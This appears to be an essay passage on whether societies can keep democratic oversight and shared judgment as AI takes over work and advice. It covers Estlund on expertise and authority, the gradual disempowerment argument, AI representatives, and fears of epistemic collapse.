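The political objection would remain even if the advice were honest and correct. The philosopher David Estlund points out that knowing better than other people does not give anyone the right to rule them. Democracies already leave interest rates to central bankers and verdicts to judges, but legislatures can change the rules these officials work under. To do that sensibly, voters and legislators need some idea of whether the officials are doing well.

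In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue that people could lose this power without any AI seizing it. Governments listen to citizens partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI did most of the work and provided most of the revenue, governments would have less reason to listen, even if elections continued. Companies would also depend less on employees and customers. Each loss would make the next harder to resist, since those with economic power can influence laws and public opinion.

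One reply is that people could have their own AI representatives, which would warn them about such changes and help them organise. Citizens could also own a share of the AI economy. These measures would help most if people adopted them early, while governments still needed their cooperation. The measures would not remove epistemic dependence, because people would have to trust their representatives to recognise and report the danger.

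Some fear a more general epistemic collapse, in which people lose any shared way of deciding what is true. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse are fairly hopeful that AI could improve public reasoning by checking facts and building up records of good forecasts. A pessimist would answer that fact-checking works only among people who agree on what counts as evidence, and that a record takes time to build. If a century of discoveries arrived within a decade, some people might accept every claim from their machines and others might reject them all. People without enhancement would then be like children in a world run by adults who could not explain their reasons to them.

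Time is less of a problem for questions that events settle quickly, since a forecaster can build a long record on those in a few weeks. People who disagree about almost everything can also trust the same technology without understanding it. Few airline passengers could explain what keeps an aeroplane in the air, but they trust aeroplanes because crashes are public and investigators look into them. Nobody has found an equally visible sign that a society has taken bad advice about its long-term future.
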